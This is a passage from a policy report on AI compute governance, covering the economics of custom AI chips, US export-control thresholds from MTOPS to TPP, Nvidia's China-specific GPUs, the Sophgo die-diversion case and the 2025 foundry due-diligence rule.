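At the same 40% utilization, a 90-day run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 H100s, and a run of 10^26 takes about 32,000. Buying 3,200 H100s costs $80 million, less than a sixth of the design cost, so no custom chip could pay for itself on a single run at the European threshold of 10^25. At 10^26, a custom chip pays for itself if it saves more than about $15,600 per H100-equivalent. It could save that much compared with an old GPU, but probably not compared with a new one.

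Someone who needs only one run would rent GPUs instead of buying them, which makes the comparison worse for custom chips. Renting H100s at $5.60 per chip-hour for the run of 10^26 operations costs about $390 million, which is less than the cost of designing a chip. Custom chips make economic sense for owners who will keep a very large number of them busy for years.

### Delays and failed ventures

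Designing an ASIC from scratch typically takes 1.5 to 2 years, according to Tom's Hardware, and the owner then has to manufacture, test and install it. The whole process can take years even when it goes well, as with OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI (2026) reports that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* because they start with the hiring of the first team in mid-2024. Tape-out came in November 2025 and the first detailed results in August 2026. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the project began.

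Many projects never get that far. Thompson and Spanuth describe the Cell processor from IBM, Sony and Toshiba, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The companies discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, shrank after three years of low sales.

The British startup Graphcore raised around $700 million to build AI chips and was valued at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2024 the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it for a reported $600 million or so. Graphcore had designed its chips around fast on-chip memory, with 900 megabytes on the second generation. That suited the smaller networks of the late 2010s, but the design's main advantage weakened as AI developers moved to larger models. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.6 terabytes of memory, which would fill the on-chip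 memory of almost 1,800 of these chips, so most of the data would have to sit in slower memory outside them.

Tesla had more money than Graphcore and a guaranteed customer. Its Dojo project produced a chip, presented in 2021, for training self-driving software on video. Elon Musk disbanded the team in August 2025, calling the planned second version an "evolutionary dead end" because Tesla was developing other chips that could do the job. He announced in January 2026 that work on a third version would resume. Meta and Microsoft have also designed AI chips, but Shan and colleagues write that neither program has made much progress despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's.

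These cases suggest that the narrowest chips carry an extra risk that their workload will disappear. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted all the attempts, and the 50% in the table is only an illustration. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion about narrow chips. It considered the mix of AI workloads too changeable to build separate chips for reading a user's text and for generating the answer, and Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip that runs the video game *Doom*.

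### Large technology companies

A company like OpenAI can easily reach the break-even number. It used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so replacing 10% of them with custom chips would save $1.7 billion if each replacement saved $10,000. Google and Amazon passed the break-even point long ago. Anthropic is hiring engineers to help design custom chips, according to The Standard. It has also held early talks with Samsung about manufacturing one, Liu reports in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

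The savings from a first custom chip are still uncertain. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, in tests on three public models, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. But Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño produces almost the same amount of text per dollar as its real competitor, Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, even though OpenAI avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Jalapeño may pull ahead once it uses a technique that the Rubin system already used, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. OpenAI supplied the figures for its own chip, and SemiAnalysis staff watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory.

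These companies' custom chips do little to undermine a training threshold, because operations run on them count toward it by law and regulators know who the companies are. The chips could matter more for rules that track only chips sold for training. Jalapeño is an inference chip, but it has several of the things that training requires: high-bandwidth memory, 32-bit arithmetic and links that connect up to 2,048 chips. OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and others for training, but inspectors can't assume that it needs them.

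### States that can't buy GPUs

The break-even formula assumes that the alternative to a custom chip is a GPU at the market price. For a state under export controls, the alternative may be a smuggled GPU or none at all. If smugglers charge $30,000 for capacity that costs $15,000 on the open market, a custom chip that costs $5,000 to produce saves $25,000. The break-even number then falls from 50,000 to 20,000. If the state can't get GPUs at any price, there is no break-even number, and the state has to decide whether the finished AI system is worth its total cost.

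A large state can afford that bill even with poor factories. *Defying Moore* puts the cost of a transistor made at 12 nanometers at about twice that of one made at 5. Khan and Mann are more pessimistic, estimating that using older AI chips raises overall costs at least tenfold. If each H100-equivalent cost ten times the $5,000 assumed above, the 32,000 needed for a run of 10^26 operations would cost $1.6 billion, and the design would bring the total to about $2.1 billion. The main drawback might be visibility, because if power use also rose tenfold, the cluster would draw about 400 megawatts instead of 40 and be much harder to hide.

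Huawei's prices also suggest that cost is not decisive for a country in this position. Computing capacity equivalent to one H100 costs about $26,000 on Huawei's Ascend 910C, slightly more than on an H100 itself. Chinese developers who buy Ascend chips therefore save no money, but they get a supply that the United States can't easily cut off. Such a country is limited much less by money than by how many chips its factories can make.

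A state in this position also has little reason to build a very narrow chip. It would want hardware that can train whatever its developers come up with, and the Ascend is a fairly general AI chip whose operations are easy to count. More exotic designs would add technical risk to a project already short of factories and memory.

### Small groups and narrow models

A small group with $10 million could rent enough H100 time, at $5.60 per hour, for about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the European threshold. The same money would not cover a set of masks for its own chip at 7 nanometers. The first Bitcoin ASICs cost far less, but their task was much simpler. A group with $30 million could perhaps design a chip on an older process, by the 2018 estimate, but would have no money left to manufacture it.

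A small group might not need much computing power, however, if it wanted a narrow model with dangerous abilities, such as some biological models. AlphaFold 2 needed less than 10^23 operations, which about 32 H100s can perform in 90 days at a rental cost of around $390,000. A custom chip could save the group at most that amount, which is less than the price of a mask set at 28 nanometers.

Custom hardware therefore adds almost nothing to the danger from narrow models, which already fall below the general thresholds when trained on ordinary GPUs. Even the revoked US order's special limit of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data would have missed a model of AlphaFold 2's size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might cover it, since it requires approval above 10^22, but regulators would also have to examine a lot of harmless research. Rules for these models would work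 better if they were based on what the model can do and what data it was trained on.

### What AI tools have changed by late 2026

AI tools could weaken the argument from cost by making chips cheaper to design. Software and verification make up 65% of the IBS estimate, and both consist largely of writing and checking code, which AI systems now do well. If the same share applied to a $500 million chip and AI cut both items by 90%, the design would cost about $210 million. At a saving of $10,000 per chip, the break-even number would fall from 50,000 chips to 21,000. In the extreme case, where a company paid only for $40 million in masks, it would fall to 4,000. Chips equivalent to 4,000 H100s can perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, just over the European threshold.

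Jalapeño provides the best evidence from an existing chip of how AI can help develop custom chips. Its developers used OpenAI's models to explore designs and speed up verification. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI assistance shrank the matrix-multiplication circuits by 10%. AI also helped with software, which had been a large obstacle for earlier custom chips. Within two months, engineers using OpenAI's coding tools got three models with downloadable weights running well on Jalapeño that weren't in the original production plan. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

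AI's contribution to the nine-month design time is harder to determine. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's partner Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from its other custom chips. Shan and colleagues credit AI too, but they add that OpenAI spent a lot of money and had an excellent team. Jalapeño shows that AI can help a rich company design a chip quickly, but because OpenAI has not published the cost, we don't know whether a poorer company could do it cheaply.

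The larger claims come from designs that nobody has manufactured. In August 2026 the American startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that the company's AI system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that can imitate the design. The company compares it with Nvidia's Jetson, a small processor for robots and similar devices, so it is far from a data-center training chip. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

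The same month, *Unemployed engineer's 7,000 lines of code replicate the AI chip AMD paid heavily for*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), described an engineer who had studied the patents of Taalas, which makes chips with a model built in. He wrote a compiler that translates a finished language model directly into a circuit layout. He claims that the resulting chip would produce 40,000 tokens per second, more than twice as many as Taalas's. Nobody has built it yet, and the engineer needs access to a 7-nanometer process and can't afford the several million dollars for a production run. Like Taalas's chips, the chip couldn't be used to train a model.

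The startup Cognichip claims its AI-assisted program can cut chip design times from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, announced seven AI agents in September 2026 and plans a general release by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cheaper design mainly lets more companies try to make custom chips. It doesn't automatically improve those chips' price or speed relative to GPUs, because GPU makers can buy or build the same tools.

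The most useful figure for regulators to watch is the total cost of a finished training chip from a company without OpenAI's resources. If it fell below $100 million, the break-even number would drop to 10,000 chips or fewer at the same saving per chip, and companies well outside today's small group of AI chip designers could afford to try. They would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Jalapeño's first published results came nine months after its tape-out.

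## What happened when export rules limited chip performance

US export rules provide the best record of how designers respond when a government limits one measure of hardware. Since 2022 Nvidia has made several GPUs to fit under the limits on AI chips. The most important were three data-center models, the A800, H800 and H20, which Chinese companies bought in large numbers before officials extended the rules to cover them. Nvidia made all three by taking an existing kind of chip, lowering a property that the rule measured, and keeping or improving the others. The limits also apply to custom chips, so switching to one would not have avoided them.

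### Speed limits for computers, 1994 to 2006

In the 1990s the Commerce Department limited computer exports based on millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a machine's design. In February 1994 a Bureau of Export Administration rule, *Computers* (1994), raised the supercomputer threshold, which had been 195 MTOPS. By 1996 most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS needed no license.

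The limits kept rising. For civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 and 28,000 in August 2000. In January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

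The government changed its export limit to follow the market. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected ordinary eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The White House thought nobody could control products made in such numbers, so it set the limit just above that rating.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of export controls ineffective, mainly because of clusters. People had already linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and one such cluster was in India. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. That obstacle has largely disappeared,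 since AI companies now routinely train on clusters.

GAO also objected to the measure itself. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. In a 1997 review, the performance of delivered machines differed from their ratings by a factor of 2. To justify the August 2000 limit, the White House had relied on industry figures and cited 22 military uses of such computers, although a study for the government had identified 172.

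The argument that buyers could go elsewhere was also weak at first. US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in these countries, according to GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*. By 2002 the Bush administration was citing clusters to justify a higher limit, as IT World Canada's *GAO* reported. If buyers could build a fast machine from small ones, there seemed little point in stopping them from buying a large one.

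GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or repairing the system, and some of them would fail for AI chips for the same reasons they ran into trouble then. One idea was to count processors, but experts couldn't agree on what a processor was. Another was to have the government choose a benchmark, but industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around its intent.

The United States replaced MTOPS in 2006, after the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The new limit was 0.75. GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials couldn't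 document how they chose that number. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed a license since 2002 would no longer need one.

The new formula counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which simulations of weapons and weather need but AI training does not. A TPU has no 64-bit floating-point circuits, so it would score zero however fast it trained models. Of all the measures the US government has used, this formula is the clearest example of one that misses specialized AI hardware. The gap mattered more later on, and in October 2022 the government added a separate limit for AI chips.

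### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second.

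The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one property. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the speed of AI arithmetic the same. The A800, a version of the A100, came out in November 2022, and the H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. There was some reason to require both conditions, since fast links matter most for training on many chips at once, and a chip without them seemed less dangerous.

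The slower links did little to stop the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold.

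DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for this run, so each H800 averaged roughly 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a GPU with full-speed links. However, DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high, so the 35% figure somewhat overstates how efficiently the chips ran. To reach this speed, the engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication and designed the model so that no token's data went to more than four servers.

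DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that limits on chips don't work, because the company bought chips that the rule allowed. IFP blames the delay in correcting the rule. Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the government stopped the sales in October 2023. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies got 790,000 A800s and H800s in total. Depending on the mix of the two, their combined arithmetic speed equaled that of 250,000 to 790,000 H100s. The new rule didn't affect chips already in China.

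### TPP, performance density and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped link speed and used total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count this as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800. It can do twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The rule restricted any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 regardless of how fast their links to other chips were.

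Designers could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling many small chips instead of one large one, so the rule also used performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters. The main restriction also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government before selling chips in a weaker band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

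Nvidia's next major chip for China, the H20, fell just below the band. It performs 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, about half the 4,800 limit. Nvidia made it from the same silicon as the H100 but switched off many of the processing blocks. The unused blocks still count toward the chip's area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9. The H20 was 1% below the band's TPP threshold and 9% below its density threshold.

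| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Restricted for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | October 2023, eased January 2026 |

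The table shows both of Nvidia's responses. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has less than half its link speed. In the H20, Nvidia restored the fast links, which the rule no longer limited, and cut arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 has, because the rule did not limit it.

### Why the H20 was good at inference

According to IFP, which cites SemiAnalysis, the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The difference comes from memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. The H20 can read 4 trillion bytes per second, about 20% more than the H100's roughly 3.35 trillion.

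The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users together. Each weight it reads then serves every user, so in 16 bits, 20 users mean about 20 operations per byte instead of one. The H20 reaches its peak of 148 trillion operations per second at 37 users. By about 44 users the H100 has caught up, and with several hundred it is 6.7 times as fast. (Long conversations shift the balance back toward the H20, because the chip also has to read stored data for each user.)

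So the H20 was poor for training but good for some kinds of inference. Officials had treated inference as the less important use, although it was becoming a larger part of training.

### Many weak chips instead of a few strong ones

Enough H20s could also train a large model directly. GAO had found the same weakness in the computer rules. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. At around $12,000 each, that is 1.3 million chips, with a combined TPP equal to that of 200,000 H100s.

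The limit did make training more expensive. Matching the arithmetic performance of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which cost about $80,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. The 1996 limits similarly raised costs for buyers who had to link small machines. A chip-performance threshold of this kind makes training much more expensive, but a rich company can still afford it.

The United States also had a cluster threshold. Exporters may not knowingly supply chips for a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed, so the three companies would have had to spread their order over almost 500 separate clusters to comply, which IFP considered very unlikely.

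IFP also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which would have required four to nine months on a cluster small enough to be legal. But the evidence that Tencent used H20s for the whole run is weak, since the published instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning.

This threshold, too, depends on number formats that AI training mostly avoids. IFP's figure of 2,700 chips is based on TF32, a format that Nvidia's matrix units multiply at reduced precision. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, a cluster would need about 4,500 chips to qualify. A cluster of specialized chips with very little 32-bit arithmetic could be far larger and still not count as a supercomputer. A newer rule uses TPP instead. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply a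 data center that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### From the H20 license to the January 2026 rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without issuing a new rule, that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, two properties that the 2023 rule had left out. But by then Nvidia had made about a million H20s in a single year, and in July the government said it would grant the licenses after all.

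After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a license for such a chip. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, includes HBM.

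The bureau evidently chose these numbers to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which it names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. The TPP limit rose from 4,800 to 21,000 in 39 months, doubling every 18 months, nearly the pace of the 1990s, although meeting the new limit only gives an exporter a chance at a license.

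The exporter has to meet several other conditions:

- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm the chip's speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size.
- The exporter must report link speed, memory size and peak power use, but the rule sets no limit on them.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
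- Sales to China may not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer must screen its customers and may not give military users remote access.

Laboratory tests are better than relying on a data sheet, and they would help even more with an unfamiliar chip. The cap on quantity is the first part of these rules to address the weakness that GAO described in 2000, but it is loose. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy 500,000. Running at 30% of their peak speed, those chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about eight days.

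### The position in December 2026

Few H200s have reached mainland China, in large part because Beijing restricts imports. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under China's own import licenses came in August. Each approved buyer could apparently get up to 100,000 chips under its US license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

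Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission from Beijing, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

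The January rule still applies, though Congress may soon add to it. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban is not yet law, and the H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review.

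### What TPP does with a specialized chip

TPP applies to any chip that multiplies and adds, whatever its maker calls it, so an exporter can't avoid the 4,800 limit by selling a custom chip instead of a GPU. A note to the rule lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and ASICs among the chips it covers. Groq's first inference chip, for example, can do 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 750 × 8 = 6,000, well over the limit.

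However, the measure treats some specialized designs more leniently than others because its new limit on memory bandwidth counts only DRAM. Groq's chip reads its weights from on-chip memory at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, 12 times the January limit, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero. A future version with a TPP of 20,000 would meet both limits. Such chips are awkward for training because their on-chip memory is small. Officials could still refuse a license, but the bandwidth limit wouldn't help them assess the chip.

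TPP also gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 can do 150 trillion operations per second in 16 bits or 600 trillion in 4 bits. The extra 4-bit speed hardly mattered when developers needed 16 bits for training. Now that Nvidia has trained a large model mostly in 4 bits, the same TPP allows up to four times as much training. GPUs with 4-bit units benefit from this as much as custom chips do. The European method would avoid this problem because it counts all operations equally.

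The rule is harder to apply to machines that aren't chips. It covers integrated circuits and computers that contain them, but LightOn's optical processor multiplies with a laser, a mirror panel and a camera. CSIS expects China to invest in fields where US controls are weak or absent, such as brain-inspired computing. That may happen, but each time the rules limited its chips, Nvidia could more easily switch off part of a finished GPU. This costs very little compared with the roughly half a billion dollars needed for a new design, and the customer's software still runs on the GPU.

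### Whether to limit memory and links as well

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap that allowed H20 exports. The government could restrict any data-center chip packaged with a kind of HBM that it already restricts when sold separately, or it could restrict chips by memory bandwidth as well as TPP and density. The first would be simpler because the definitions already exist, but it would miss chips with other kinds of memory. IFP notes that the second is easier to adjust as technology changes, and the January rule follows that approach.

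The case against more limits is that each one also covers products nobody is worried about. The TPP limit already covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for Chinese gamers. A limit on link speed alone would be much worse, because it would cover network switch chips, which move enormous amounts of data but do no AI arithmetic.

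How a rule combines its limits matters more than how many it has. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded *every* limit. This approach affects few harmless products, but a designer can avoid the rule by lowering whichever property is least useful to the customer. Applying a rule to chips that exceed *any* limit prevents this but affects more harmless products. The January 2026 rule takes this stricter approach, since a chip that exceeds either limit is not eligible for case-by-case review.

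For memory bandwidth, the stricter approach would cause little disruption at present. The fastest gaming cards reach about 1,800 gigabytes per second, less than half the H20's figure, so a limit at 4,000 would hardly affect consumer products. It would mainly affect scientific computing, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Link speed works better as a second condition for chips that also have substantial computing power. Both limits would need regular review, because the computer limits of the 1990s came to cover ordinary office servers within a few years, and memory is improving quickly too.

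No export limit applies to a chip that China designs and makes itself. James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late to win back the Chinese market from domestic chips. If so, American controls on chip sales will have less and less influence on which chips Chinese developers train with, and controls on the factories and memory needed for domestic chips will matter more.

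## Control of chip factories and memory supply

A custom AI chip usually needs the same factories, memory and packaging as a GPU, so governments can restrict its manufacture even if their rules on finished chips don't cover it. The record of such controls is mixed. TSMC made more than two million AI processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei, which it was barred from supplying, before anyone reported a problem. The US government then tightened its rules within three months. Checks at foreign factories have much less effect on a state with its own, but China's factories still produce far less AI computing power than TSMC does.

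### The inputs a custom chip shares with a GPU

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include cheap chips from old production lines. TSMC's share of the most advanced processors is around 90%. Most AI chips use versions of its 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

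蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that GPUs and other AI accelerators kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometer lines full that quarter. A newcomer with a custom design has to compete with Nvidia, Google and Apple for manufacturing capacity.

Chip factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the type that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and prints the finest patterns. A factory can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

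Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers increasingly need advanced foundries too, because each stack of HBM sits on a logic chip called a base die. 蘇 attributes part of Samsung's foundry growth to orders for base dies on advanced processes. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts the memory and the processor side by side on a layer of very fine wiring.

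Some specialized chips don't need everything on this list. Groq's and Taalas's chips need neither HBM nor the packaging that goes with it, and a chip designed for an older process needs no EUV machine. But the HBM-free designs are poor at training or incapable of it, and getting the same compute from an older process takes far more chips and power.

### The Sophgo case

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. TSMC had been barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. It told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die. Sophgo, an affiliate of the Bitcoin-mining chip maker Bitmain, denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

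US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated almost three million. Huawei combines two such dies in its Ascend 910C, which has 0.77 times the speed of an H100. The dies were therefore equivalent to roughly 770,000 to 1.15 million H100s, before losses in packaging. That is at least 17 times the number of H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 operations.

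The US government responded quickly once it knew, but Huawei kept the dies. In November 2024 the government ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and issued a new rule on foundries. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC had the design files and made the product in huge numbers without recognizing that it was for Huawei, which is a worrying precedent for custom chips. TechInsights could discover the link only because Huawei was selling the processor. If a company kept every chip in its own data center, as the Bitcoin miner ASICMiner originally planned to do, no outsider could buy one and open it.

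The Ascend is a fairly general AI chip and TSMC's mistake was about the customer, so the case doesn't show that an unusual design can get past a foundry more easily than an ordinary one. A foundry might find a narrower chip harder to recognize as an AI processor, but it would still see the size of an order for two million large dies.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) no longer lets a foundry rely solely on a customer's description of a chip. The bureau reasons that customers may lie about performance, that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze the design file, and that performance is hard to judge even with the file. It adds that a customer can have another company package a modest-looking die into a much faster product.

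The check works as follows:

1. The foundry looks at its own process. If it makes a logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or finer, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat), the bureau presumes that the chip is a restricted data-center chip. This applies wherever the chip is going.
2. The presumption falls away if the designer is *approved* or *authorized*. The government has vetted approved designers individually. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that mostly belong to international export-control arrangements. They can't have a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and they must let the foundry report on their orders.
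3. For any other designer, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies can package the chip and confirm the same thing.
5. If none of these applies, the foundry has to follow the rules for restricted chips and get a license where they require one.

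The limit is higher for products without HBM, at 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An earlier warning sign for foundries was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

Foundries estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million per square millimeter, the limit of 30 billion allows 300 square millimeters of silicon, a little over a third of the area of an H100. Number formats and circuit layout don't affect the result, so this is one of the few measures in any rule that doesn't depend on how a digital chip computes.

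A specialized chip can still do more with the same number of transistors. Groq's first chip has 26.8 billion, below the transistor limit, but its TPP of 6,000 is above the export limit of 4,800. A packager's confirmation would remove the presumption, but the chip would remain restricted because of its speed. Enforcement would then rely on the exporter to report that speed honestly, which is the weakness the bureau wanted to remove.

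The higher limit for products without HBM also favors chips like Groq's, although it still restricts them considerably. On-chip memory normally takes six transistors per bit, or 48 per byte. With a limit of 40 billion transistors, even a chip made entirely of memory could hold only about 830 megabytes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.6 terabytes, which would fill more than 1,900 such chips.

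### Who has to report what

The first list of 33 approved designers included Nvidia, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras, but not OpenAI, Groq, Etched or Taalas. Approval depends on a company's record of following export rules, its ownership, its ability to prevent misuse and similar factors.

The foundry sends the government a quarterly report on each authorized designer, listing its name, its products and the quantity of each. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. A new company ordering tens of thousands of AI processors would appear in these reports even if it sold none of them.

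The authorized status was supposed to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval and would have stayed authorized for only 180 days after applying. Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to December 31, 2026, because the bureau needed more time to process applications. The bureau expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

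Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, so as companies win approval, the government will lose its quarterly figures on their orders. That is reasonable if the only aim is to keep chips away from China, since the government trusts these companies not to divert them. But if the government wants to know how much training hardware exists, the reports on Google, Amazon and Broadcom would be the most useful. They would also prevent errors like Epoch AI's early overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

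### The November 2026 changes

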